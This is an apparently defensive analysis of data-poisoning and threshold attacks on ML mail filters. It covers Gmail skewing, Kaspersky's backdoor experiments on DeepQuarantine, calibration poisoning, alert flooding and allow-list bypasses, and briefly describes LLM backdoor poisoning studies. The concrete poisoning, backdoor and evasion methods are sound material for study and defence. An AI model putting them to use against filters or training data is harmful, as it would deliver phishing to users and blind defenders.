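*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein calls this model skewing, because the attacker pollutes the training data to shift the classifier's boundary between good and bad mail. The post gives no figures for the accounts involved or for any extra spam delivered, so it is good evidence that attackers keep trying but not that they succeed.

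Skewing is an integrity attack. Bursztein calls the corresponding availability attack "feedback weaponization", in which people file false reports to get legitimate users or content penalised. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's rating in two app stores. Bursztein also shows a black-market post about using Google to harm a competitor. Neither example involves email, but an attacker could easily do the same there by subscribing to a rival's newsletter from many accounts and reporting every issue as spam.

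An attacker can skew a filter with spam it sends to accounts it controls. But it can get a particular sender blocked only if those accounts receive that sender's mail. This is easy with a newsletter but hard with invoices that a supplier sends to one customer.

However, false spam reports may do longer-lasting damage. When skewing gets spam into inboxes, some honest recipients report it, but few subscribers will move a newsletter out of a spam folder they rarely open.

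Bursztein advises providers not to tie penalties directly to user reports. They should first assess whether the reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence. They should also not assume that whoever benefits from fake votes arranged them, because Google has often seen attackers boost legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get innocent users punished. A saboteur could similarly cast fake "not spam" votes for a competitor's newsletter, hoping that the mail provider would punish the competitor for manipulating votes.

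### Limiting each account's influence

Bursztein's defences against skewing include limiting how many training examples each user can contribute. Suppose 2,000 honest users each report a campaign as spam once, and the filter relies on the proportion of spam votes. An attacker with 50 accounts sends 200 copies to each account and marks every copy "not spam".

| Attack | "Not spam" votes counted | Share of all counted votes that call it spam |
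|---|---|---|
| 50 accounts, 200 votes each, no cap | 10,000 | 17% |
| 50 accounts, 200 votes each, cap of one vote per account | 50 | 98% |
| 10,000 accounts, one vote each, cap of one vote per account | 10,000 | 17% |

With the cap, the attacker needs 200 times as many accounts to get the same result, but at the price alleged in the Mizhen case, that raises the cost only from 75 cents to $150. The cap is more useful when combined with clustering, since 10,000 accounts voting for the same campaign leave a much clearer pattern than 50.

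Bursztein also suggests giving less weight to each further report from the same user. If an account's second vote counts as 1/2, its third as 1/3 and so on, 200 votes add up to about 5.9. The 50 accounts together then count as 294 votes, and votes for spam make up 87% of the weighted total. This keeps more of the information from honest people who report a lot, but it doesn't reduce the influence of 10,000 accounts that vote once each.

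The example also favors the defender by assuming 2,000 honest votes. Few people see a campaign while it is in the spam folder, and those who agree with the filter have no reason to click anything. Even a small number of "not spam" votes may therefore be nearly all the votes it gets.

Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues took a different approach in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (2009), combining a shared filter with a personal one for each user. Their system counts each word in an email twice, once as it stands and once with the recipient's user name attached. If a user called Barney wants mail about Viagra and most others do not, the system can learn that "viagra" suggests spam in general but that "BARNEY_viagra" does not. Barney's unusual votes then have less effect on everyone else's mail.

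The researchers tested this on 3.2 million emails from 400,000 users. Pairing each user with each of the 40 million distinct terms gave 16 trillion combinations, too many to store a separate weight for each. The researchers therefore used a hash function to assign every combination to one of a fixed number of slots, and combinations in the same slot shared a weight. With about four million slots, the combined filter let through 30% less spam than a single shared filter when both misclassified 1% of legitimate email.

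To simulate malicious users, Attenberg and colleagues randomly labeled the mail of 20% or 40% of the recipients in a public collection of 75,419 emails. With enough slots, the combined filter did better than the shared one. The researchers argue that random labels are a harder test than consistently false ones, because a personal filter can learn to reverse the votes of someone who always lies.

That argument applies to an account that votes often. If 10,000 accounts each cast one false vote for the same campaign, each personal filter learns from only one example, while the shared filter learns from all 10,000. Personal filters have much the same weakness as a cap on votes.

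### Deciding whose reports to trust

A provider can also weight reports by each user's record. *Trusting Spam Reporters* proposes a filter that gives more weight to reports from reliable users. The anti-spam company Cloudmark describes a related method in *A Reputation-Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam*. It tracked how often the wider community agreed with each person's reports.

Under such a system, a newly bought account can have little influence until it builds a record. But a hijacked account already has its owner's record, and a patient attacker can earn one by voting honestly on obvious spam. Agreement with the community is also a poor test when the attacker's accounts cast most of the votes on a message. More generally, Sirivianos, Kim and Yang argue that collaborative filters that run across many independent computers often assume, unrealistically, that everyone reports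 truthfully.

Honest users also make mistakes, and people asked by researchers to sort messages into spam and legitimate mail have got between 3% and 7% wrong. Attenberg and colleagues add that users disagree about what counts as spam, especially with newsletters and business mail. A provider therefore cannot treat every wrong vote as sabotage.

In a company, phishing is rare enough that even careful reporting is unreliable. The example filter in the first section delivered 25 phishing emails and 98,505 legitimate ones. Suppose employees report 15 of the phishing emails and only one in a thousand of the legitimate ones. The security team receives 15 correct reports and about 99 mistaken ones, so only 13% are correct. If the company retrained its filter on these reports without checking them, most of the new "phishing" examples would be legitimate mail.

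An outsider cannot buy accounts at a company by the thousand, but needs far fewer to have an effect. Twenty false reports about one supplier would outnumber the 15 correct reports in this example, and they would not stand out among the other 99 just for being wrong. A reviewer would be more likely to notice that they all concerned the same supplier or came from the same few accounts. Companies therefore need someone to check reports before the filter learns from them, although some triage agents also learn from the written corrections of the analysts who check.

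### Testing a retrained filter before release

Even with limits on voting, some false labels will get into the training data. Bursztein therefore recommends comparing each new classifier with the previous one before release. In a "dark launch", both classify the same incoming mail, but only the old one's results take effect. Engineers can also run an A/B test, which uses the new classifier for a fraction of users, or test it on past mail.

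Comparing the verdicts of the old and new classifiers is a good way to find sudden changes. If the old classifier quarantined 2,000 messages from a group of senders and the new one would deliver them all, an engineer can open a few and see whether they are spam, even if nobody has labelled that campaign beforehand. The number of changed verdicts is less informative on its own, because spam changes constantly and a good update will also change many verdicts.

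A patient attacker could keep each change small. If an alarm sounds when more than 1% of verdicts differ between one week's classifier and the next, an attacker who shifts 0.5% a week will not trigger it, but could shift up to 5% in ten weeks. Also comparing the new classifier with one from several months earlier would make this harder.

False votes from an attacker's accounts can corrupt a filter's evaluation as well as its training. This can happen if the provider uses users' votes to judge an A/B test, or old votes to judge a test on past mail.

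Bursztein's other check is a "golden dataset", a curated collection of attacks and normal messages that every new classifier must classify accurately before release. Attackers cannot change its labels by voting. Its main limitation, which also weakened RONI against focused attacks, is that it can reveal errors only on the kinds of mail it contains.

If a test set of 10,000 messages includes 20 examples of the scam an attacker is promoting, a classifier that misses all 20 loses only 0.2 percentage points of overall accuracy, which might not be enough to stop its release. A release rule that sets a minimum detection rate for each type of scam would catch the problem. No rule will help if the set contains no examples of the scam, and the test would also miss a backdoor unless some of its messages happened to carry the marker. Engineers can keep the set more current by checking a sample of the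 messages on which the old and new classifiers disagree, then adding them with correct labels.

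## Kaspersky's attack on its own quarantine model

The Moscow security company Kaspersky poisoned one of its own mail classifiers to test whether the usual pre-release checks would reveal the attack. The classifier, DeepQuarantine, is a neural network that temporarily holds suspicious mail rather than blocking it. The experiments assume an attacker who wants it to quarantine everything a rival company sends.

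### A second look at suspicious mail

Kaspersky's filters miss some messages from new spam campaigns. They would catch most of these after the next update, but by then the messages are in people's inboxes. *DeepQuarantine for Suspicious Mail* (Benkovich, Dedenok and Golubev, 2020) describes a way to catch them by delaying suspicious messages. After a message passes the ordinary filters, software on the customer's machine sends some of its headers to Kaspersky, where a neural network decides whether to delay it. A delayed message waits in a quarantine folder while Kaspersky updates the filters, which then scan it again. The filters block the message if a new rule matches, and otherwise it reaches the inbox late.

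The network uses the order of a message's headers and the contents of two of them, X-Mailer and Message-ID, but not the message body. X-Mailer names the program that sent the message, and Message-ID is an identifier with a string of characters, an @ sign and a domain. Each mail program writes these headers in its own way, so they have to be consistent with one another. Spammers often use their own sending programs, which forge the headers badly. One fake PayPal email had a Message-ID with random characters and no domain.

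Benkovich and colleagues trained the network on 120 million messages and tested it on 40 million later ones. About 40% of the messages in each set were spam. At the threshold they chose, recall was 82.3% and precision 99.8%. In a four-week trial on real mail, the network detected up to 30% of the spam that had previously got through.

### Labels without a report button

Kaspersky cannot label 120 million messages by hand, so it takes the labels from its wider anti-spam system, according to *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, an article from around the end of 2021 on its research site, Securelist. The system gives each message a verdict and, if the customer has agreed to share data, sends the headers and the verdict to Kaspersky, which uses the verdict as the training label.

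The anti-spam system uses the whole message to assign a label, but the network learns only from the headers. An attacker can therefore combine headers like the rival's with a body that is obviously spam. The body gets the message labeled as spam, and the network learns to associate the rival's headers with spam. The attacker only has to send mail to Kaspersky's customers, whereas the spammers who tried to skew Gmail's filter needed accounts from which to click "not spam".

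The labels are correct, as in Nelson and colleagues' focused attack on SpamBayes, so checking them by hand would not help. But headers are much easier to guess than the words of a future email, because anyone who has received an email from the rival can read them.

Malware classifiers have a similar weakness. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi and Meyer (2020) planted backdoors without controlling the labels. They note that such classifiers often learn from crowdsourced collections, to which an attacker can contribute. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues added small malicious patterns to harmless Android apps, and antivirus engines then labeled the apps as malware. Classifiers trained on those verdicts learned from false labels.

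At least one real incident resembles these attacks. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, somebody used a code-mutating tool to make variants of a ransomware file. The variants turned up on VirusTotal, a service that collects antivirus verdicts. Some of them would not run, but they still received the label of the original ransomware family.

### Three poisoning experiments

Kaspersky retrains its spam models often because spam keeps changing, and each retraining gives an attacker another chance to attack them. In Kaspersky's *How to keep a business safe from attacks through AI’s machine-learning*, Benkovich recalls that the team wanted to know whether the attack would work, how many emails it would take and whether they could prevent it.

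The researchers added headers imitating the chosen company, all labelled as spam, to the clean training and test sets, poisoning both in the same proportion in each experiment. The article gives the proportions as "0.1, 1.5 and 10%", probably a misprint for 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%. It discusses results at 1% and 5% and shows five score distributions per experiment, enough for those four proportions and a clean model.

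The first experiment was plain skewing. The poisoned headers copied the company's header order and X-Mailer field, and their Message-ID consisted of a random string of the right length followed by the company's domain. At around 5% poisoned data, the model's scores strongly favoured quarantining genuine emails from the company. To see which parts of the headers mattered, the researchers hid one part at a time and measured how the score changed. With less poison, the score depended mainly on the Message-ID. Once the attack worked, it depended about equally on all three parts.

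The second experiment planted a backdoor. Some mail programs write the sending time into the Message-ID, so the researchers gave the poisoned headers a timestamp matching the day of the new model's release. The model would then quarantine the company's mail on that day. The backdoor required only 0.1% poisoned data, a fiftieth of the share needed for skewing. The researchers tested no smaller share, so even less might have been enough.

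The timestamp may not explain the whole difference. At 0.1%, the score depended on the start of the domain, the mail program and the header order, and it depended mostly on the timestamp only at 1%. The poisoned headers were also more alike than in the first experiment, where the identifiers were random, and that alone may have made them easier to learn. At 1%, the model wrongly quarantined more mail from other companies whose Message-IDs begin with a timestamp.

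In the third experiment, the researchers dated the poisoned headers a year after the release, because an attacker is unlikely to know the release date. The model's scores for the company's current mail did not change, which suggests that the date does matter, and none of the tests revealed the poisoning. The researchers consider this the most dangerous result, but it shows only that the backdoor stays hidden, because they report no test on mail carrying the later date. Frequent retraining also makes a long delay harder for the attacker, whose examples would have to stay in the training data, or keep arriving, until that date.

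DeepQuarantine only delays mail, and the second scan would normally release it, so Securelist's warning that a poisoned model could cut off the rival company's correspondence with Kaspersky's customers seems too strong. A delay can still make a bid miss its deadline. The damage would be worse if the attacker's spam led Kaspersky to write a new filter rule that also matched the rival's headers.

A backdoor can also let spam through. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) gives the example of training messages that look like spam, carry a small watermark such as an invisible pixel, and are labeled "not spam". The filter learns to classify messages with the watermark as "not spam", and the attacker adds it to later spam. If the labels were assigned automatically, the attacker would first have to get the marked messages past the other filters.

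### Why precision and recall hardly moved

In all three experiments, precision and recall on the test set stayed almost the same, so Kaspersky could have released the poisoned models. The results of the 2020 test, which used about 16 million spam and 24 million legitimate messages, help to show why. Suppose the rival sent 2,000 of the legitimate messages, all of which the original model delivered and the poisoned model quarantines. Suppose also that the poisoned model recognises all the attacker's messages in the test set and treats other mail as before.

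| | Clean model, clean test set | 0.1% poison added | 5% poison added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in the test set | 16,000,000 | 16,040,000 | 18,000,000 |
| Spam quarantined | 13,168,000 | 13,208,000 | 15,168,000 |
| Legitimate mail quarantined | 26,389 | 28,389 | 28,389 |
| Recall | 82.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| Precision | 99.80% | 99.79% | 99.81% |
| Rival's mail quarantined | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The rival loses all its mail, but precision changes by only a hundredth of a percentage point. With 5% poison, both measures improve, because the test set contains two million of the attacker's messages and quarantining them counts as correct. Cleaning the test set would remove those detections from the score but would not expose the attack, because the extra 2,000 false positives would lower precision only from 99.80% to 99.78%.

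Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2020) use the term "subpopulation attack" for poisoning that makes a model fail on one group's ordinary data. In one such attack, Dahme (*Poisoned Acoustics*, 2026) relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of a traffic-sound dataset, as cars. The resulting classifier mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, but its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

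Measuring the errors for each type of vehicle exposes Dahme's attack. A mail provider could similarly measure errors for each sender, but there are a huge number of companies, and many send too few messages for a reliable estimate. It could start with the senders whose quarantine rate has risen most since the last release.

### Comparing the old and new scores

The researchers also looked for a statistical test to compare the scores of the old and new models, but standard tests did not work. With a large amount of mail, the tests found significant differences even between two models trained on clean data. With a smaller sample, they often found no significant difference, since the sample might not include any mail from the targeted company.

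The team then built a test on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. If each distribution is a heap of sand, the work is the amount of sand moved times the distance it travels. For scores between 0 and 1, the formula is:

*W* = ∫₀¹ |*F*_old(*s*) − *F*_new(*s*)| d*s*

Here *F*(*s*) is the share of messages that score *s* or less. The researchers calculated the distance on legitimate mail only, so the attacker's spam could not improve the result, as it can with precision and recall. To find out how much change is normal, they repeatedly resampled the scores of clean models trained in different periods. A new model fails the test if its distance from the old one is larger than ordinary retraining would explain.

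The test raised no alarm for normal models, and it detected both the skewing and the backdoor set for the release date. Its success is surprising. If the rival's 2,000 messages in the example jump from a score of 0.05 to 0.95 while other legitimate mail keeps its old scores, the distance is 2,000/24,000,000 × 0.9, or 0.000075. Raising every message's score by 0.000075 would produce the same distance, and ordinary retraining could easily do that. The company Kaspersky chose may have sent a larger share of the mail, or the poison may also have raised the scores of mail from other companies with similar headers. Securelist gives neither the company's mail volume nor the distances, so it is hard to know how small a target the test could protect.

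The test missed the delayed backdoor because no legitimate message available at release carried the later date. The old and new models therefore scored all the test mail similarly. Running both models side by side on live mail would also miss the backdoor until the date arrives. Securelist recommends searching the training data for possible markers instead.

These particular markers would be easy to find. Training takes place before release, so a training message stamped with the release date, or with a date a year later, has a date in the future. Kaspersky could discard messages whose Message-ID contains a date well after they arrived. It could also put future dates into copies of legitimate headers and check whether their scores jump. Neither measure would help against a marker unrelated to dates.

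### The share or the number of poisoned messages

Of 120 million training messages, 5% is 6 million and 0.1% is 120,000. Securelist expects its monitoring to detect millions of poisoned emails. The monitoring might well miss 120,000, especially if the attacker sent them from many hijacked computers. But Kaspersky did not vary the size of the training set, so its experiments cannot show whether a backdoor needs 0.1% of the data or a fixed number of messages.

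For language models, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes from scratch, the largest on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. When they fine-tuned existing models on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, the number again mattered most. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, found the same across 161 fine-tuning runs, although their backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

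Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, including 500 that had a white patch in the corner and the false label "7". When the researchers added the patch to other kinds of digit, the classifier mistook 9.8% of them for sevens. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled digits without patches to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. The classifier learns from the clean digits that the patch, not the digit, goes with the false label. In their experiments with language models, the backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

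Something similar may happen with mail. The rival's genuine emails have the same domain and mail program as the poisoned ones, but they lack the marker date and are labeled "legitimate", so they could help the model associate the spam label with the date. Plain skewing uses no marker, so the genuine emails directly contradict the poisoned ones. The attacker probably has to outweigh them, as the SpamBayes attacker had to outweigh the ham containing a word. If so, skewing the filter against a small supplier would take far fewer messages than skewing it against a large bank.

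The share of poisoned data does matter for some kinds of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, 2026) measured how much poison without a trigger lowers a language model's general quality, and found that the damage grows roughly as a power of the poisoned share.

The evidence is less clear for text classifiers. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) tested poisoned shares from 0.5% to 10% on three datasets. The attack's success rate rose from 0 to about 60% on the hate speech dataset, but was close to 100% on film reviews at a share of only 1% or 2%. Accuracy on clean text stayed around 90% throughout. Raising the share of a fixed dataset also raises the number of poisoned examples, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number either.

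An attacker also needs less poisoned data if the marker is stronger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse a simplified classifier mathematically. If the attacker cuts the poisoned share to a hundredth of its original size, the marker must be ten times as strong for a linear model, but only about three times as strong for a model that learns its own features. Their analysis assumes unlimited training data, so it cannot show whether a fixed number of examples would be enough.

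If backdooring a mail filter also depends on the number of poisoned messages rather than their share of the training data, a backdoor in DeepQuarantine might require hundreds or thousands of messages instead of 120,000. Any limit on the share of training data from one source would then have to be very strict, since even a 0.01% limit would allow 12,000 messages.

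## Threshold manipulation: shifting the cut-off for quarantine

An attacker can get a phishing email delivered without changing its score, by raising the threshold or by having the message exempted from it. One way to raise the threshold is to corrupt the mail the defender uses to calculate it. The evidence for this comes from experiments, mostly outside email. An attacker can also create so many false alarms that people raise the threshold themselves or stop checking. Tools for flooding network sensors with false alerts have circulated for years, but their use against a mail quarantine is an inference. An allow-list or a trusted-sender score can also let a message skip the threshold check. The security company Barracuda described one such phishing email, which had a trusted spam score, in October 2026.

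### What the threshold should be

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the best threshold from the costs of the two kinds of error. Suppose a message has probability *p* of being phishing, and correct decisions cost nothing. Quarantining it costs (1 − *p*) × *c*_FP on average, where *c*_FP is the cost of a false positive. Delivering it costs *p* × *c*_FN, where *c*_FN is the cost of a false negative. Quarantine is therefore cheaper when:

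*p* > *c*_FP / (*c*_FP + *c*_FN)

If a missed phishing email does 50 times as much harm as a wrongly held message, the threshold for quarantine is a 1/51, or about 2%, probability of phishing. The filter should then quarantine even a message that is 97% likely to be legitimate. The harm can include wasted time as well as lost money.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, and an attacker may be able to change how a security team perceives that ratio. People who find their mail in quarantine complain, but a delivered phishing email may go unnoticed until somebody loses money. If complaints lead the team to act as though a missed phishing email costs only 9 times as much as a false positive, the threshold rises to 10%. The filter then delivers everything between 2% and 10%. If 1,000 messages a week fall in that range and 5% of them are phishing, the filter delivers 950 more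 legitimate messages and 50 more phishing emails. At the original costs, the company saves 950 units and loses 2,500.

A change to the threshold can look smaller on the filter's settings page than it is, because a score is seldom a true probability. Suppose a filter learned from equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails, but only 0.5% of a company's mail is phishing. By Elkan's formula for adjusting to a new base rate, a score of 0.80 means a probability of about 2%, and 0.96 means about 11%. Elkan also notes that simple Bayesian classifiers tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, even when they rank examples correctly, and recommends finding the threshold by experiment. Such experiments require labelled mail, which an attacker may be able to corrupt.

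### Resetting the SpamBayes thresholds

Nelson and colleagues' dictionary attack on SpamBayes raises the scores of ham. As a defence, they tried a "dynamic threshold", which replaces the filter's fixed boundaries between ham, "unsure" and spam with ones calculated from the training mail.

An attack may raise every score without changing the order of the messages. Suppose three ham messages score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, and three spam messages score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.75. A threshold of 0.35 separates them. If an attack adds 0.2 to every score, one ham message rises to 0.40 and crosses the threshold. But all the spam still scores higher than all the ham, so raising the threshold to 0.55 separates them again.

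To find the new thresholds, the researchers trained a filter on half of the training mail and used it to score the other half. They then applied a utility function to each possible threshold *t*:

*g*(*t*) = *S*(*t*) / (*S*(*t*) + *H*(*t*))

Here *S*(*t*) is the number of spam messages that score below *t*, and *H*(*t*) is the number of ham messages that score above it. Both count errors, so *g* is the share of errors that are missed spam. It rises from near 0 at a very low threshold to near 1 at a very high one. One version of the defence put the boundary between ham and unsure where *g* was 0.05, and the boundary between unsure and spam where it was 0.95. Another used 0.10 and 0.90, which left a narrower unsure range.

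The researchers tested both versions on a 10,000-message inbox, half of it spam, with attack messages making up between 0.1% and 10% of the training mail. The filter never labelled ham as spam, however large the attack, and it labelled only a moderate amount of ham as unsure. But it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even with only 1% attack messages.

A likely reason is that the dictionary attack does not raise all scores equally. Spam that already scores close to 1 can hardly rise further, but ham can rise until its scores overlap with those of spam, and then no threshold can separate the two.

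The utility function may add to the problem, because it fixes the ratio between the two kinds of error but not their number. If 2 ham messages score above the threshold and 38 spam messages score below it, *g* is 0.95. With 100 ham messages above and 1,900 spam messages below, *g* is still 0.95, but the filter would miss 1,900 of the roughly 2,500 spam messages in the half used for testing.

The paper's conclusion calls the defence successful, but its account of the experiment says the defence failed to separate ham and spam adequately, which seems fairer. Nelson's thesis mentions the defence only briefly, as a method that reduced false positives but increased false negatives. If a company delivers unsure mail, the attack gets spam into inboxes, and if it sends unsure mail to reviewers instead, they have to sort nearly all the spam by hand. Either result could persuade the company to abandon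 the filter.

### Poisoning the calibration data

A defender can also choose the threshold to meet a target false-positive rate, using a set of calibration messages believed to be legitimate. For example, a company might have 10,000 such messages and want to quarantine no more than 0.1% of them, so it sets the threshold where ten score higher. None scores above 0.96. An attacker then gets 11 messages that score 0.97 into the set. Any threshold below 0.97 would now quarantine at least 11 messages, which exceeds the target. The threshold therefore rises to 0.97, and the filter delivers any phishing email that scores no higher than that.

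The attacker needs only one message more than the number of errors the target allows, so a stricter target makes the attack easier. The attacker could get the messages into the set with false "not spam" votes, or by sending harmless messages written in the style of phishing, which an honest reviewer would correctly label as legitimate.

Using this method to block legitimate mail is much harder. The attacker would have to add 10,000 low-scoring messages to double the number of permitted errors to 20. All 20 would come from the company's ordinary mail, so its false-positive rate would double to 0.2%. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) makes the same distinction for searches for new particles, where high-scoring contamination makes a detector less sensitive and low-scoring contamination can push the false-alarm rate above its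 target.

One defence is to assume that some of the calibration data is false. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) considers an attacker who can alter a limited number of calibration points, and finds the most cautious threshold consistent with such an attack. By similar reasoning, the company could allow for 11 forged messages by setting the threshold so that 21 messages score above it instead of ten. The forged messages would then not raise the threshold above its original level. Without an attack, however, the filter would hold about twice as much legitimate mail as intended.

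Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, split the calibration data into separate sets, calibrate on each and combine the results by majority vote. They prove that this limits the influence of a given number of poisoned examples, and they test it on image classification. A simple majority vote would not help the company in the example, because its target is so strict. With five sets of 2,000 messages, each set would allow two errors, so three forged messages would corrupt one set and nine would corrupt a majority. An attacker who could predict each message's set would therefore need nine forged messages instead of 11.

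A more direct defence is to keep outsiders' mail out of the calibration data unless a trusted reviewer has chosen and checked it. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) assumes a similar separation in its tests, where the attacker can contaminate the training data, up to 10% of its original size, but cannot alter the labelled data that sets the threshold.

A protected set goes out of date as ordinary mail changes. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), an outdated threshold let the false-positive rate reach 1.94 times its target. The paper also proves that a rule that updates the threshold from unlabelled data and keeps false positives down during harmless change must miss some attacks, because harmless change and contamination can look identical without labels. The paper's updating method kept the false-positive rate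 below its target in all the tests with drift, but achieved only 63% to 67% of the detection power possible with full knowledge. A company can avoid some of this loss by having reviewers regularly label a fresh sample of mail.

### Moving the baseline slowly

An attacker can also gradually shift what a system treats as normal activity. Nelson's thesis tests this "Boiling Frog" attack on a detector that monitors a large computer network for floods of traffic meant to disable a service. Each week the detector learns the main patterns in the previous week's traffic, and it raises an alarm when new traffic departs from them by more than a threshold. The attacker sends extra traffic along the route of the planned flood and increases the amount every week, so that the detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal.

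Before the poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of simulated floods. When the extra traffic raised the average load on the affected links by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. Before each retraining, the detector discarded any traffic it flagged as abnormal, but at the slower growth rates this removed only about 5% of the attacker's traffic. Nelson used simulated traffic for this test because the real traffic varied so much from week to week that the detector often performed poorly even without an attack.

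Nelson also tested a more robust detector, Antidote, which uses medians to learn the patterns and set the threshold. A few extreme values can move an average a long way but hardly affect a median. After ten weeks of growth at 2% a week, Antidote missed fewer than 20% of the floods, while the original detector missed more than 50%. Faster growth raised Antidote's miss rate for a few weeks, but the rate then fell because Antidote rejected increasing amounts of the attacker's traffic. Antidote changes both parts of the detector, so this comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the threshold.

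Some monitors adjust their threshold after every observation to keep the alarm rate constant. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a common rule of this kind:

*q*_new = *q*_old + *η*(*e* − *α*)

Here *q* is the threshold, *α* is the target alarm rate, and *e* is 1 if the observation sets off an alarm and 0 otherwise. The step size *η* controls how fast the threshold moves.

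Suppose a mail filter used this rule to quarantine 1% of messages, with a step size of 0.001. Each quarantined message would raise the threshold by 0.00099, and each delivered message would lower it by 0.00001. An attacker could raise the threshold by about 0.1 by sending 100 decoys that land in quarantine, then send the real phishing email. The filter would have to deliver at least 9,900 messages before the threshold returned to its original level.

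A slow change would be harder to notice. If all scores rose by one millionth with each message, the filter would end up quarantining 1.1% of mail instead of 1%. Atarmla proves that in such a case the quarantine rate depends on the speed of the change, not its total size. The filter would still quarantine 1.1% after the scores had risen by 0.2, so an administrator who watched only the quarantine rate would see almost nothing wrong.

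Atarmla also proves that no detector that must tolerate harmless drift in either direction up to a certain speed can be guaranteed to detect an attacker who pushes scores up at twice that speed. If harmless drift pulls scores down at the maximum speed at the same time, the scores rise at only the permitted speed, so the detector can't distinguish the attack from harmless drift. Atarmla tested the formulas in simulations, not on mail.

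### Filling the review queue

Suppose a company's analysts review the 500 highest-scoring suspicious messages each day, and a phishing email ranks 150th. An attacker needs to add at least 351 higher-scoring decoys to push it out of the top 500, so that nobody reviews it that day. If the attacker adds 400 decoys that outrank everything else, the analysts see only 100 of the 500 messages they would otherwise have reviewed.

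This helps the attacker directly if the system delivers unreviewed messages, or if the phishing email is already in an inbox and a review would have removed it. If unreviewed mail stays in quarantine, the phishing email stays there too, but the decoys delay legitimate mail, which may lead to complaints and pressure to raise the threshold.

Network security has a longer record of such attacks. *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation* (2008) describes "alert flooding", in which an attacker sends traffic that imitates intrusion attempts. The false alerts can overload the sensor or the analyst and hide a real intrusion. Tools such as Stick and Snot automated the method. Version 1.8 of one detection system made flooding harder by requiring at least three pieces of network traffic, instead of one, to trigger an alert.

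Alerts can also get lost without a deliberate flood. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the breach of the US retailer Target as an example of the danger of "drowning in noise" when a security product has raised alerts. It does not suggest that the attackers created the noise, so the case supports only the claim that overload is dangerous.

*RADAMS* (2021) models attacks that deliberately exhaust analysts' attention, which it calls informational denial-of-service attacks. A new alert can interrupt an analyst who is still working on the last one. Some alerts go uninspected at first, and others remain undecided even after a full inspection. The model ranks both kinds for later inspection, but in a mail system a delay of a few hours may give a recipient time to enter a password.

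A flood of decoy messages may still help an attacker after it ends. According to *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), analysts who constantly face poor alerts adopt blanket suppression rules and skim by severity, which leaves blind spots that attackers can exploit. For example, if analysts respond to a week of decoy parcel notices with a rule that closes every report about parcels, the rule will still close reports of real parcel phishing after the decoys stop.

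*Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) proposes limits that make a flood require more of the attacker's resources as it grows. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) combines an alert rate limit with software that looks for alerts that are part of a larger attack, to reduce the risk of suppressing important ones.

Reviewers could group similar messages and clear 400 near-identical decoys with one decision. The attacker would then have to vary the decoys, or make the real email resemble them so that reviewers dismiss it with the group. Reviewers could also pick some messages at random. If 900 messages are waiting and reviewers choose 450 by score and 50 at random from the rest, the email ranked 550th has an 11% chance of being reviewed. A single email at that rank would probably escape review, but if a campaign sent 20 such emails, reviewers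 would probably catch at least one.

### Exceptions that skip the comparison

An allow-list names senders whose mail a filter should accept, so an attacker who can send as one of them may be able to ignore the threshold. Microsoft's rule that email rated "high confidence phishing" always goes to quarantine applies only if a company's MX record, which tells other mail servers where to deliver its mail, points to Microsoft 365. If the record points to another vendor's filter, several settings can cause Microsoft's filter to deliver such email, including a mail flow rule that bypasses spam filtering, a user's list of safe senders, and the administrator's lists of allowed senders and domains.

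An exception can override less certain verdicts even without another vendor's filter. Microsoft's *MC1009923*, a notice to administrators, explains that an allow entry for a sender or domain overrides spam and ordinary phishing verdicts, but not high confidence phishing verdicts. To override a high confidence phishing verdict, an administrator has to submit the message to Microsoft.

When an administrator reports a blocked message as legitimate, the system may create an exception to its filtering. According to Microsoft's *Manage allows and blocks in the Tenant Allow/Block List*, if the filter blocked the message because the sender's address looked forged, the system may create an allow entry for the sender. If the filter blocked it for impersonating a particular person, the system may add the sender or domain to a list of trusted senders. An administrator who mistakes a convincing phishing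 email for a false positive could therefore make it easier for the same sender's next email to get through.

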